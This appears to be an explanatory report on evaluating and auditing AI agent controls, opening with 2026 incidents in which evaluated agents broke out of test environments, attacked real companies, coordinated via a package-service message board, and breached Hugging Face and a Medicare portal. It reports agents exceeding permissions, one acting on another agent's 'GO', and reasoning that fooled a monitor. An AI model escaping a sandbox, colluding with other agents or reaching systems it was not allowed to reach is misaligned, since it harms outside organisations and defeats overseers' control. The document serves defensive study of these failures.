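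Companies measure how well a model can hack by having it break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access. The environment, which belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluation company, was actually online. Neither company had noticed, and Anthropic blames a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between them.

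Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real.

An artifact review limited to documents could easily have missed the connection, because the instructions matched what Anthropic believed about the environment. A negative test would almost certainly have found it. For an environment that is supposed to be offline, this means trying to open an outside web page from inside it and confirming that the attempt fails. Anthropic writes that carefully validating all internet paths beforehand would have helped surface the problem sooner. One attempt from one machine would not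 be enough, since other machines may be configured differently and somebody may change a setting between runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now calls for this check before every evaluation.

Reconstruction would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. An assessor who reconstructed 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six. Searching all the records for outside addresses would have worked much better, but Anthropic didn't do this until OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught them.

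Anthropic later found that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### A sandbox that had passed its tests

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and use a weakness in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without direct internet access. The agents could install software through an internal package service, which had internet access to fetch packages. OpenAI had "tested and validated" this sandbox, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents then combined previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, and also used the service to leave messages for one another.

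METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating. OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and Redwood Research states that the investigation did not include checking OpenAI's own report. The account of what happened before 7 July therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

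OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI blocked the known routes over the next two days and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July.

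The connection test that would have exposed Anthropic's problem would probably have passed here, because the sandbox did block direct access. The team needed a test that starts from the failure, just as a test of payment controls might send a wrong refund straight to the payment system. The team could have assumed that an agent had taken over the package service, then checked what the agent could reach from there, without knowing of any particular flaw. That test would probably have shown that a single service stood between the agents and the internet. A careful artifact review of the network design might have shown this too.

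An artifact review would also have shown that OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these evaluations. It is less clear whether a reviewer would have objected, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off other safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the reviewer could have assumed that leaving out the monitors was part of the same decision.

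The decision of 27 June is a good subject for a scenario walkthrough. If the facilitator had announced that isolated agents were exchanging messages, participants would have had to decide whether that was enough to stop a run and who could order it. The exercise would probably have exposed missing rules, because OpenAI has since promised clearer ones on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It might also have revealed a communication problem. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the messages colleagues had seen in May.

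OpenAI could also have checked whether its tasks were solvable. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some may have had no solution. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable in principle, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for workarounds.

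### The Medicare portal

In the third case, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, but some reports, including WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), give 18 July. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

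A test for internet access would have been useless, because the agent was supposed to use the web. A better negative test would ask a question whose answer is behind a locked page on a dummy website. To pass, the agent would have to report that it couldn't get the answer. This test might have exposed the problem, though that is less certain than in Anthropic's case, because an agent that stops at one locked page may not stop at another.

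The notification was a separate failure. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Reports of 84 days count from 18 June, the date in the United States when the breach happened.) It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials found out nine days after it was sent. OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, an Australian minister concedes that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracts hoaxes.

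A one-hour walkthrough would very likely have found this weakness. The facilitator would say that an agent has broken into a foreign government's website, then ask whom the team would call and by when. A team with no answer would have found the gap without knowing how the model behaves. Services Australia could have run the same exercise as the agency receiving the report, starting with an email that looks like a hoax. But an exercise would not have guaranteed a prompt call, since the company could still have spent a month checking its facts.

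### Allowing for hindsight

For the on-call staff, the alert of 27 June was one of an unknown number, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. It looks decisive now because we know what followed. The disclosed cases are also all failures, so a reviewer who objected to every test environment would have caught all of them without helping anyone distinguish safe environments from unsafe ones.

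It is fairer to ask whether an assessor would have written a given check without knowing the outcome. An assessor could easily have thought to try connecting from an environment that was claimed to be offline, because the test follows from the claim. The same assessor would not have thought to test for the exact flaw in OpenAI's package service.

Finding a problem also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff noticed the message board twice before the attack on Hugging Face, but the evaluations continued. No method of finding faults would have helped much if people had responded to its findings in the same way.

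OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI also writes that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. We should expect a monitor tuned on an incident to find that incident, so detecting a different incident would be a harder test.

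Some of what happened would probably have escaped all five methods. An assessor can assume that the package service has flaws, but could not reliably have predicted which ones the agents would find or how they would combine them. Probably no one would have foreseen how far the agents would adopt each other's goals. In one case, an agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. It is hard to think of a persona that would have suggested this.

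In a third example, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on the models' own statements, and that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

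Such failures are a reason to limit the damage that unpredicted behaviour can do. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended, regardless of the flaws in the models' reasoning.

### The practices of 16 October

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating highly capable agents. The document's title uses "super intelligence", which MeriTalk explains is the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices cover near-misses as well as what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. What OpenAI observed in late May would probably have counted as at least a near-miss.

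National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe the practices in detail. Several of them resemble the five methods, though the matches in the right-hand column are a judgement:

| What operators should do | Closest method |
|---|---|
| Test controls before use, with people and AI systems trying to defeat them | Negative tests |
| Attack their own monitors, and allow for agents' outputs that target the monitors | Negative tests with planted cases |
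| Hold drills and set shutdown policies, including for monitor outages | Scenario walkthrough, then a drill |
| Keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which someone can reconstruct an agent's actions | Reconstruction |
| Confirm before a restart that monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown all work | Artifact review and negative tests |
| Check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident | Negative tests |

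Operators should also start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and should record the remaining risk. The practices described in these accounts set out what to check but don't specify how many trials to run or what failure rate is tolerable.

Nothing in the table corresponds to persona review, and the main published criticism is about people such a review might have included. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. He says four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. None of the outside organisations he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

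He overstates the neglect somewhat, since the practices do tell operators to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. His company also has an interest in the subject. But his point about records is good. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, it would have lost its records of the breach about a week after OpenAI's email. He also notes that the practices tell a developer to revoke only the credentials it controls, which leaves the victim to find and cancel any others. A developer could test for both problems by giving an outside organisation's security team a sample notification and asking what they would need to investigate it.

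### Restarting and replaying

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why repairing known faults is not enough. The company had blocked the escape routes it had found, but the agents got out again the next day through another route.

In an incident replay, a team feeds the recorded actions to the repaired controls in a closed copy of the system and checks that the controls now block, alert or stop as they should. Anthropic tested its newer controls on its incidents in a similar way. The monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. A set of classifiers from its commercial products would have blocked two of the three main incidents. New monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without this test, Anthropic might have relied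 on those monitors to catch the kind of incident that had prompted it to improve them.

A successful replay would still have been weak evidence that OpenAI's restart was safe. OpenAI had closed the route used in the June break-in, so a replay of it could have passed on 6 July, and the agents would have escaped on 8 July anyway. A recording also can't adapt when a control blocks one of its steps. It continues with the next one, whereas a live agent would look for a way round. After the exact replay, a team should therefore change the route while keeping the forbidden result the same, and let a live agent continue from the point where the control stopped the recording. The retailer could replay the slow approval service, then try an error message and a dropped connection.

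OpenAI's later conditions for resuming work were stricter. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. On 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI first wanted smaller training runs and evaluations to show how the models behave, validate the safeguards and provide more evidence that the models act as intended. It was also approving other research one workload at a time, limiting network access and requiring monitoring and review. It made monitoring of the models' reasoning compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or evaluated with tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

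The 30-minute rule is the easiest of these to check. It reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had found a reason to stop it. The conditions for the largest run are vaguer. OpenAI did not say in that post what result would count as enough evidence, so an outsider reading it could not have told whether the company had met its conditions or relaxed them.

Anthropic resumed its internal cyber evaluations after adding a real-time monitor and moving high-risk tests to more isolated environments. Outside evaluators could resume once they agreed to its new practices. Some high-risk training environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand.

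### Keeping the tests themselves safe

These incidents all began as tests, and some of the tests were meant to help decide which safeguards a model needed. Testing for dangerous abilities often requires switching safeguards off, since a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. A model with few safeguards can then reach real systems if the test environment fails to contain it.

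Lu proposes nested containment. Evaluators may relax selected safeguards inside the sandbox, but an outer boundary stays in force throughout, and neither the agents under test nor those helping to run the test can change it. Evaluators can then let an agent leave the inner sandbox and watch what it does next. They must stop the test if it could affect real people or systems, exceeds agreed limits or becomes too hard to monitor. Prevention matters most at the outer boundary, because shutting an agent down can't undo what it has already done to another organisation.

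The same rule applies to tests of the boundary. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model try to escape before an evaluation begins, but only under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should be told to stop and report if it gets out. The October practices likewise allow AI systems to attack controls only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems.

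Anthropic also wants limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A description can be false, and in Anthropic's incidents a false one may have made real systems look like part of the exercise. An instruction still can't replace an enforced boundary, because a model can ignore it.

Some abilities are hard to measure in an environment sealed off from the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own testing, and reported in August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions there. For tests that need access, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. If they can't, the case for running the test on the open internet looks weak.

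A second boundary also adds little protection if it depends on the same service as the first. OpenAI is now adding network limits at the sandbox and separate ones in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet. The retailer can do something similar with little effort. Its staging copy should hold no password for the real bank account and have no way to email real customers. Before each round of tests, an engineer should confirm both by trying to send one cent and one email from the staging copy.

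## Who should carry out the evaluation?

Assessors who are freer to report bad news about a control usually know less about how it works. OpenAI, for example, had tested its own sandbox before its agents escaped from it. An outside assessor might have doubted the package service sooner, but would first have had to learn that it existed.

The retailer has four candidates for evaluating the refund agent's controls. The entries below are judgements, and a particular team may be better or worse than its row suggests:

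| Assessor | Knowledge | Access | Cost | Incentive to report bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The control's builders | Best at the start | Everything | Low | Weak, because a fault delays their own launch |
| A separate internal team | Good after some study | Nearly everything, if senior managers insist | Moderate | Better, but the team has the same employer |
| An outside assessor | Little at first | Whatever the contract allows | High | Strong, unless the assessor hopes for more work from the retailer |
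| An AI system | Whatever its users supply | Whatever permissions they grant | Low per check | None of its own, so it depends on who runs it and who reads the results |

The people who build the controls should test them even if someone else carries out the evaluation. An engineer can explain a rule she wrote in a minute, while an outsider might take a week to find it. But if she finds a serious flaw, she has to tell her manager that her own code will delay the launch. A reviewer from another department, such as an accountant, doesn't have this conflict of interest, provided that she doesn't report to someone pushing for the launch, such as a head of customer service who wants the AI agent running before Christmas.

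### Internal audit at AI companies

Large companies have an established way to give an assessor an employee's access without making her answer to the people she assesses. An internal audit team examines the company's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, published in December 2025, proposes this for the developers of the most advanced models and compares three levels of audit:

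| Level | What the auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's behaviour and its built-in safeguards | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access rights, logs, monitors and incident response | Less quickly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object and who can stop a release | Slowly | Low | Low |

At the model level, auditors could test, for example, whether the classifiers (programs that screen a model's output) still block harmful answers when someone is trying to get past them. At the system level, they would check whether the live service's logs capture the interactions that matter, since logs that are complete in a test environment may have gaps in production.

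The cheapest level of audit might have been the most useful to OpenAI in June 2026, when the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. An auditor could have asked who was allowed to stop a run, and on what grounds, without understanding the agents.

The proposal favours an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, so that the company can keep its most sensitive material with its own staff. It also recommends auditing some things more often than others. It cites a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's behaviour could be three models out of date.

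This comparison is theoretical. The weak point is probably the board, which may be as keen to launch as everyone else. The proposal cites a warning that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

### Grading an assessor's independence

Auditors traditionally treat independence as a matter of yes or no. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol, first posted in September, that grades it from 0 to 3 on three scales. They call these principal, substrate and evidence independence:

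| Grade | Who the assessor answers to | What an AI assessor shares with the audited system | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model, instructions and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | The same managers, but in a second team | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Ordinary logs, which the operator or provider could alter |
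| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed records that an outside witness has registered |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the assessor | No AI component | Records made in protected hardware that proves which code ran |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its scores on the three scales. An audit by a regulator would score 0 if the auditor used the audited company's model to read the agent's own reports. A company that won't reveal which model its assessor uses can score no more than 1 on the second scale.

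Ghanem and Al-Bander also give a formula for the probability that an audit reports a fault the audited system missed:

probability = chance of reporting what the audit finds × chance of finding the fault × record factor

The record factor is 1 if the records could reveal the fault and 0 if they couldn't.

Suppose the retailer's internal auditors give the ordinary logs to a second AI agent and ask it to find duplicate refunds that the refund agent failed to flag. Both agents use the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause the two agents share. Out of 1,000 faults, the refund agent misses 100. The second agent misses 90 of these for the same reason and catches nearly all of the other ten, about 9.9. Its chance of finding a missed fault is therefore 9.9%. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what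 it finds, so the result is:

0.6 × 9.9% × 1 = 5.9%

If the second agent used a different vendor's model, its chance of finding the fault would be 50.9%, and the result would rise to about 31%. If the retailer instead hired an outside firm that used the same model as the refund agent, the result would rise only to 8.9%. Based on these numbers, the retailer should prioritize using a different model for the second agent over hiring an outside firm.

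None of these percentages comes from an audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 60% and the 90%, and the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary both. The figure for a different vendor has some basis in an earlier study, where nine AI judges from seven model families made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. But those judges were scoring text, and nobody knows whether AI auditors would behave the same way.

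Under the protocol's formula, an internal audit of this kind finds nothing in the worst case. This is because the formula assumes that an operator who alters ordinary logs leaves no trace in them, which makes the record factor zero. The assumption is reasonable, but the result doesn't show how well auditors perform. The formula also ignores anything the human auditors notice themselves, so 5.9% describes only what the second agent adds. It has no penalty for false alarms either, so an agent that flagged every refund would score very well.

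In the model, adding more reviewers that share a substrate soon stops helping because they all miss the same faults. Taiko Toeda repeated the calculations and published a correction showing that the data on AI judges fit a different model equally well. Both models give a 4.94% chance that two reviewers miss the same fault. The chance that all nine reviewers miss the same fault is 4.64% in the original model and 0.94% in the alternative. Only an experiment with at least three reviewers could show which model is right.

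The three scales are still worth using without the formula. They take a few minutes to fill in, and the retailer would see from them that its second agent adds little independent judgment.

### AI systems as assessors

Assessors often have no choice but to use AI, because there is too much to read. Nobody could go through the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned by hand. The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's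 parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the warnings are the researchers' own.)

Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence at any grade but leave the verdict to a named person with the authority to withhold it. For the most important checks, they prefer an ordinary program with fixed rules, such as the retailer's script that compares the bank statement with the approvals. Such a program doesn't use a model, so it can't share one with the agent. The script and the agent could still make the same mistake if the engineer who set up both had misread the refund policy.

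### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had already tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company to examine its monitoring of agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose anything it removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

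On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its own part:

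| Assessor | What it assesses | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results, monitors and approved staff | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, with few details | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
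| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, activity and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks with selected models, tests, results, safety-case documents and researchers | Findings, after redaction, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

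METR can set its own priorities within that one training run. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors, but METR and OpenAI had not settled the scope. That assessment would be the most direct examination of a control. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Apollo's publication terms are the clearest. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

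This clearly improves on the summer pilot, when readers could not tell that anything was missing. But as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out, outsiders still can't check how Apollo reached its conclusions when the supporting evidence stays secret.

The main complaint is that assessors have too little access. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely. Tomek Korbak, a dismissed OpenAI employee who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's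 pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The critics are right that this is less access than an employee has, and the July outage shows why the difference matters. An assessor who could speak only to people chosen by the leaders who handled the outage might never have heard about the messages that other staff had seen in May, while one who could search Slack might have found them in an afternoon.

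None of the four assessors could score above 2 on the protocol's first scale, because OpenAI engaged them itself. Their evidence would probably score 1 because most of it comes from OpenAI's own records. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

### Which outside assessments are voluntary?

OpenAI links these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. OpenAI writes that the signatories "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary,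 and no court can enforce it. OpenAI could end or narrow the programme without breaking a law, although it might break its contracts with the assessors.

Some laws require an assessment but give little detail on what makes the assessor independent. Since 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the law's definition of independence covers only the auditor's ties to the company. An auditor could therefore meet it while using the same model as the hiring software. Under the EU AI Act, companies assess some high-risk systems themselves and outside bodies assess others, but the Act also doesn't address shared models or altered evidence. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assigning responsibility for checking their risk management and reporting the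 results to the board. The code doesn't specify whether an outsider does the checking.

### The dispute over common standards

Assessors can mean quite different things when they call their work "independent." The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, writes that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' work inconsistent and hard to compare. This problem arises even among OpenAI's four agreements, because each assessor has different access and Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

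Many of those who want more outside assessment would profit from it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, but Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator and won one of the four places seven weeks later. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn readers to keep such incentives in mind when someone with a stake in the assurance market proposes a framework. Their own paper includes an example, in which Certisyn, a verification company, gave itself a 2 for the independence of its records. Certisyn's author concedes that an organisation grading itself scores 0 on that scale.

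The usual objection to setting standards is that they would soon be out of date, and it has some merit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, sending a prompt and judging the answer. A standard written then might not have covered an agent that spends three days looking for a way out of its sandbox.

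Tests of a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, but that is a much weaker argument against setting standards for assessors. A rule that every report must state who paid for the evaluation, what the assessor could not see and what the company removed from the report would have been as useful in 2023 as it is now. Regulators could set those rules first and leave the choice of tests open.

### Where an outsider or an insider matters most

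Reconstruction needs an outsider most, because it tests whether a stranger can follow the records. An engineer who remembers the refund will fill gaps in them from memory without noticing. The outsider can be someone from the same company, such as an accountant, if she had no part in the case and her manager has no stake in the launch.

A scenario walkthrough depends most on insiders. An outsider can run the session and may find it easier to keep pressing a manager who gives vague answers. But only the on-call employee knows whom she would call at two in the morning, and only the engineer knows what the payment system does after thirty seconds. The six outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked for three months with little company contact and still could not say whether some of the analyses missing from it existed.

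## Which methods should a team use, and in what order?

Few teams have time to use all five methods thoroughly on every control, and much of that work would be wasted. The retailer doesn't need 299 trials to check whether its log has a field for the approver's name. It can choose methods that test the claims its launch depends on, then apply them more thoroughly where a failed control would allow more harm.

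### Examine, interview and test

The best-known official scheme for such choices is NIST's guide SP 800-53A, which reached its fifth revision when NIST (2022) updated it in January of that year. It has three methods. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapt them for contractors that hold sensitive government information:

- To **examine** is to review, study, inspect or analyse something, such as a policy or a setting.
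- To **interview** is to hold discussions with individuals or groups.
- To **test** is to exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

In one of their examples, an assessor can check a limit on who holds powerful accounts by examining the list of accounts, interviewing the system administrators and testing the mechanism that enforces the limit. The retailer could check access to its stop control the same way.

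The five methods fit this scheme fairly well. Artifact review and reconstruction are forms of examining, a scenario walkthrough is mostly a group interview, and negative tests fall under testing. Persona review starts as examining and becomes testing once real approvers take part.

NIST sets the thoroughness of each method with two attributes. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is, and coverage is how many things and people it includes. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* describes the levels, here in simplified form:

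| | Basic | Focused | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, reading a document | Look for required content and obvious errors | Study it more closely | Analyse whether it is correct, complete and consistent |
| Depth, watching a mechanism or activity | See whether it appears to work as intended | Investigate it actively as well | Analyse it in detail, and follow up with more observations |
| Coverage | A representative sample | The sample plus particularly important items | A larger sample still |

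An assessor can get wide coverage with little depth by trying each of the 31 forbidden tools once, or the reverse by reading every line of one payment tool's code.

NIST doesn't expect an organisation to use every method on every item. The organisation chooses whatever meets the objective most cheaply while giving enough confidence for the decision about risk. (The overview belongs to an older revision of the controls. NIST no longer updates the worked examples it introduces, but says that assessors may still use them as models.)

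### Setting the depth by the harm

An older edition of the guide, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, bases the rigour of an assessment on three factors: the system's security category, how much assurance the organisation wants, and the controls it has chosen. The category reflects how much harm a security failure could do. But a single category would be too coarse for the refund agent, because its four controls guard against very different losses.

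The retailer can instead consider each claim and what would happen if it were false. The main method in each row comes from the earlier comparison of methods and claims, and the depth is a judgement:

| Claim | If it is false | Main method | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system holds every refund above $200 for approval | One wrong refund could empty the account | Negative tests | Comprehensive |
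| Approvers refuse nearly all wrong refunds | Large wrong refunds go out with a person's approval | Persona review with real approvers | Focused |
| The on-call employee can halt refunds within 15 minutes | Losses continue, at $22,800 an hour in the walkthrough's scenario | Walkthrough, then timed drills | Focused |
| The agent can use only the tools on its list | The agent could issue store credit that nobody approves | Negative tests | Basic, but on every tool |
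| An outsider can explain any refund from the records | The retailer can't settle a dispute or trace a fault | Reconstruction | Focused |

Reducing the possible harm sometimes takes less work than examining a control further. NIST says that assessments gather information and don't themselves produce security, and it advises organisations to balance what they spend on controls against what they spend on assessing them. If the bank refuses to pay out more than $30,000 a day from the agent's account, the account can no longer be emptied because an approval step failed. The retailer might then tolerate a failure rate just under 5% instead of 1%, which takes 59 trials without a failure to show, instead of 299. The cap is a new control and needs its own test, but that test is a single attempt to pay $30,001, which takes a minute.

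### A minimum for low and high harm

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Developers on each project decide for themselves by choosing unusual cases to test, sampling past runs or setting an acceptable failure rate.

The minimums below are therefore a proposal. The low-harm system is an agent that sorts customer emails into folders, where employees still read every email. The high-harm system is an agent that changes medicine orders in a hospital.

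| Method | Email sorter | Medicine orders |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact review | One person compares the main settings with the documents | Two people review every control separately, including its code, with some planted faults |
| Reconstruction | One case | Several cases, including a refused order, a failed one and a handover between shifts |
| Scenario walkthrough | A ten-minute talk with the person who would switch the agent off | Sessions with doctors, pharmacists and engineers, followed by unannounced drills |
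| Persona review | None | Trials with real staff at the pace of a busy ward |
| Negative tests | One for each control, plus one harmless email that must go through | Enough independent trials to support the tolerated failure rate, plus testers who adapt |

The email sorter needs about a day of work, because a misplaced complaint may wait a few hours but somebody will still read it. For the hospital agent, even the right-hand column may not be enough. If one wrong order could kill a patient and the team can tolerate only one failure in 100,000 orders, the team would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. It would do better to spend the money on a design in which a pharmacist has to release every order.

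A low-harm system can also become a high-harm one with little new code. Once the email sorter is allowed to close complaints by itself, it needs more than the minimum in its column.

### The cheapest order

Suppose that the retailer is comparing two vendors' agents and will reject either at the first blocking finding (a fault that the team must fix and retest before deployment). It wants to spend as little time as possible on an agent it is going to reject. For each method, it estimates the days of work and the chance of a blocking finding. The figures are invented:

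| Method | Days | Chance of a blocking finding | Days ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Artifact review | 2 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Scenario walkthrough | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Negative tests | 8 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Persona review | 2 | 0.10 | 20 |

If the findings are independent, the cheapest order runs from the lowest number in the last column to the highest. To see why, take two methods that come one after the other. Method A costs *a* days and has a chance *p* of a blocking finding, and method B costs *b* days with a chance *q*. The team runs the later method only if the earlier one finds nothing, so the expected costs are:

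A first: a + (1 − p)b

B first: b + (1 − q)a

Running A first is cheaper when qa < pb, or equivalently when a/p < b/q. Swapping the two doesn't affect the cost of the other methods, because the chance of getting past both A and B is the same in either order. A team can therefore start with any order and keep swapping neighbours until the last column is sorted.

For the five methods, the expected cost is the sum of each method's days multiplied by the chance that the team gets that far:

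1 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.405 × 8 + 0.2025 × 2 ≈ 6.6 days

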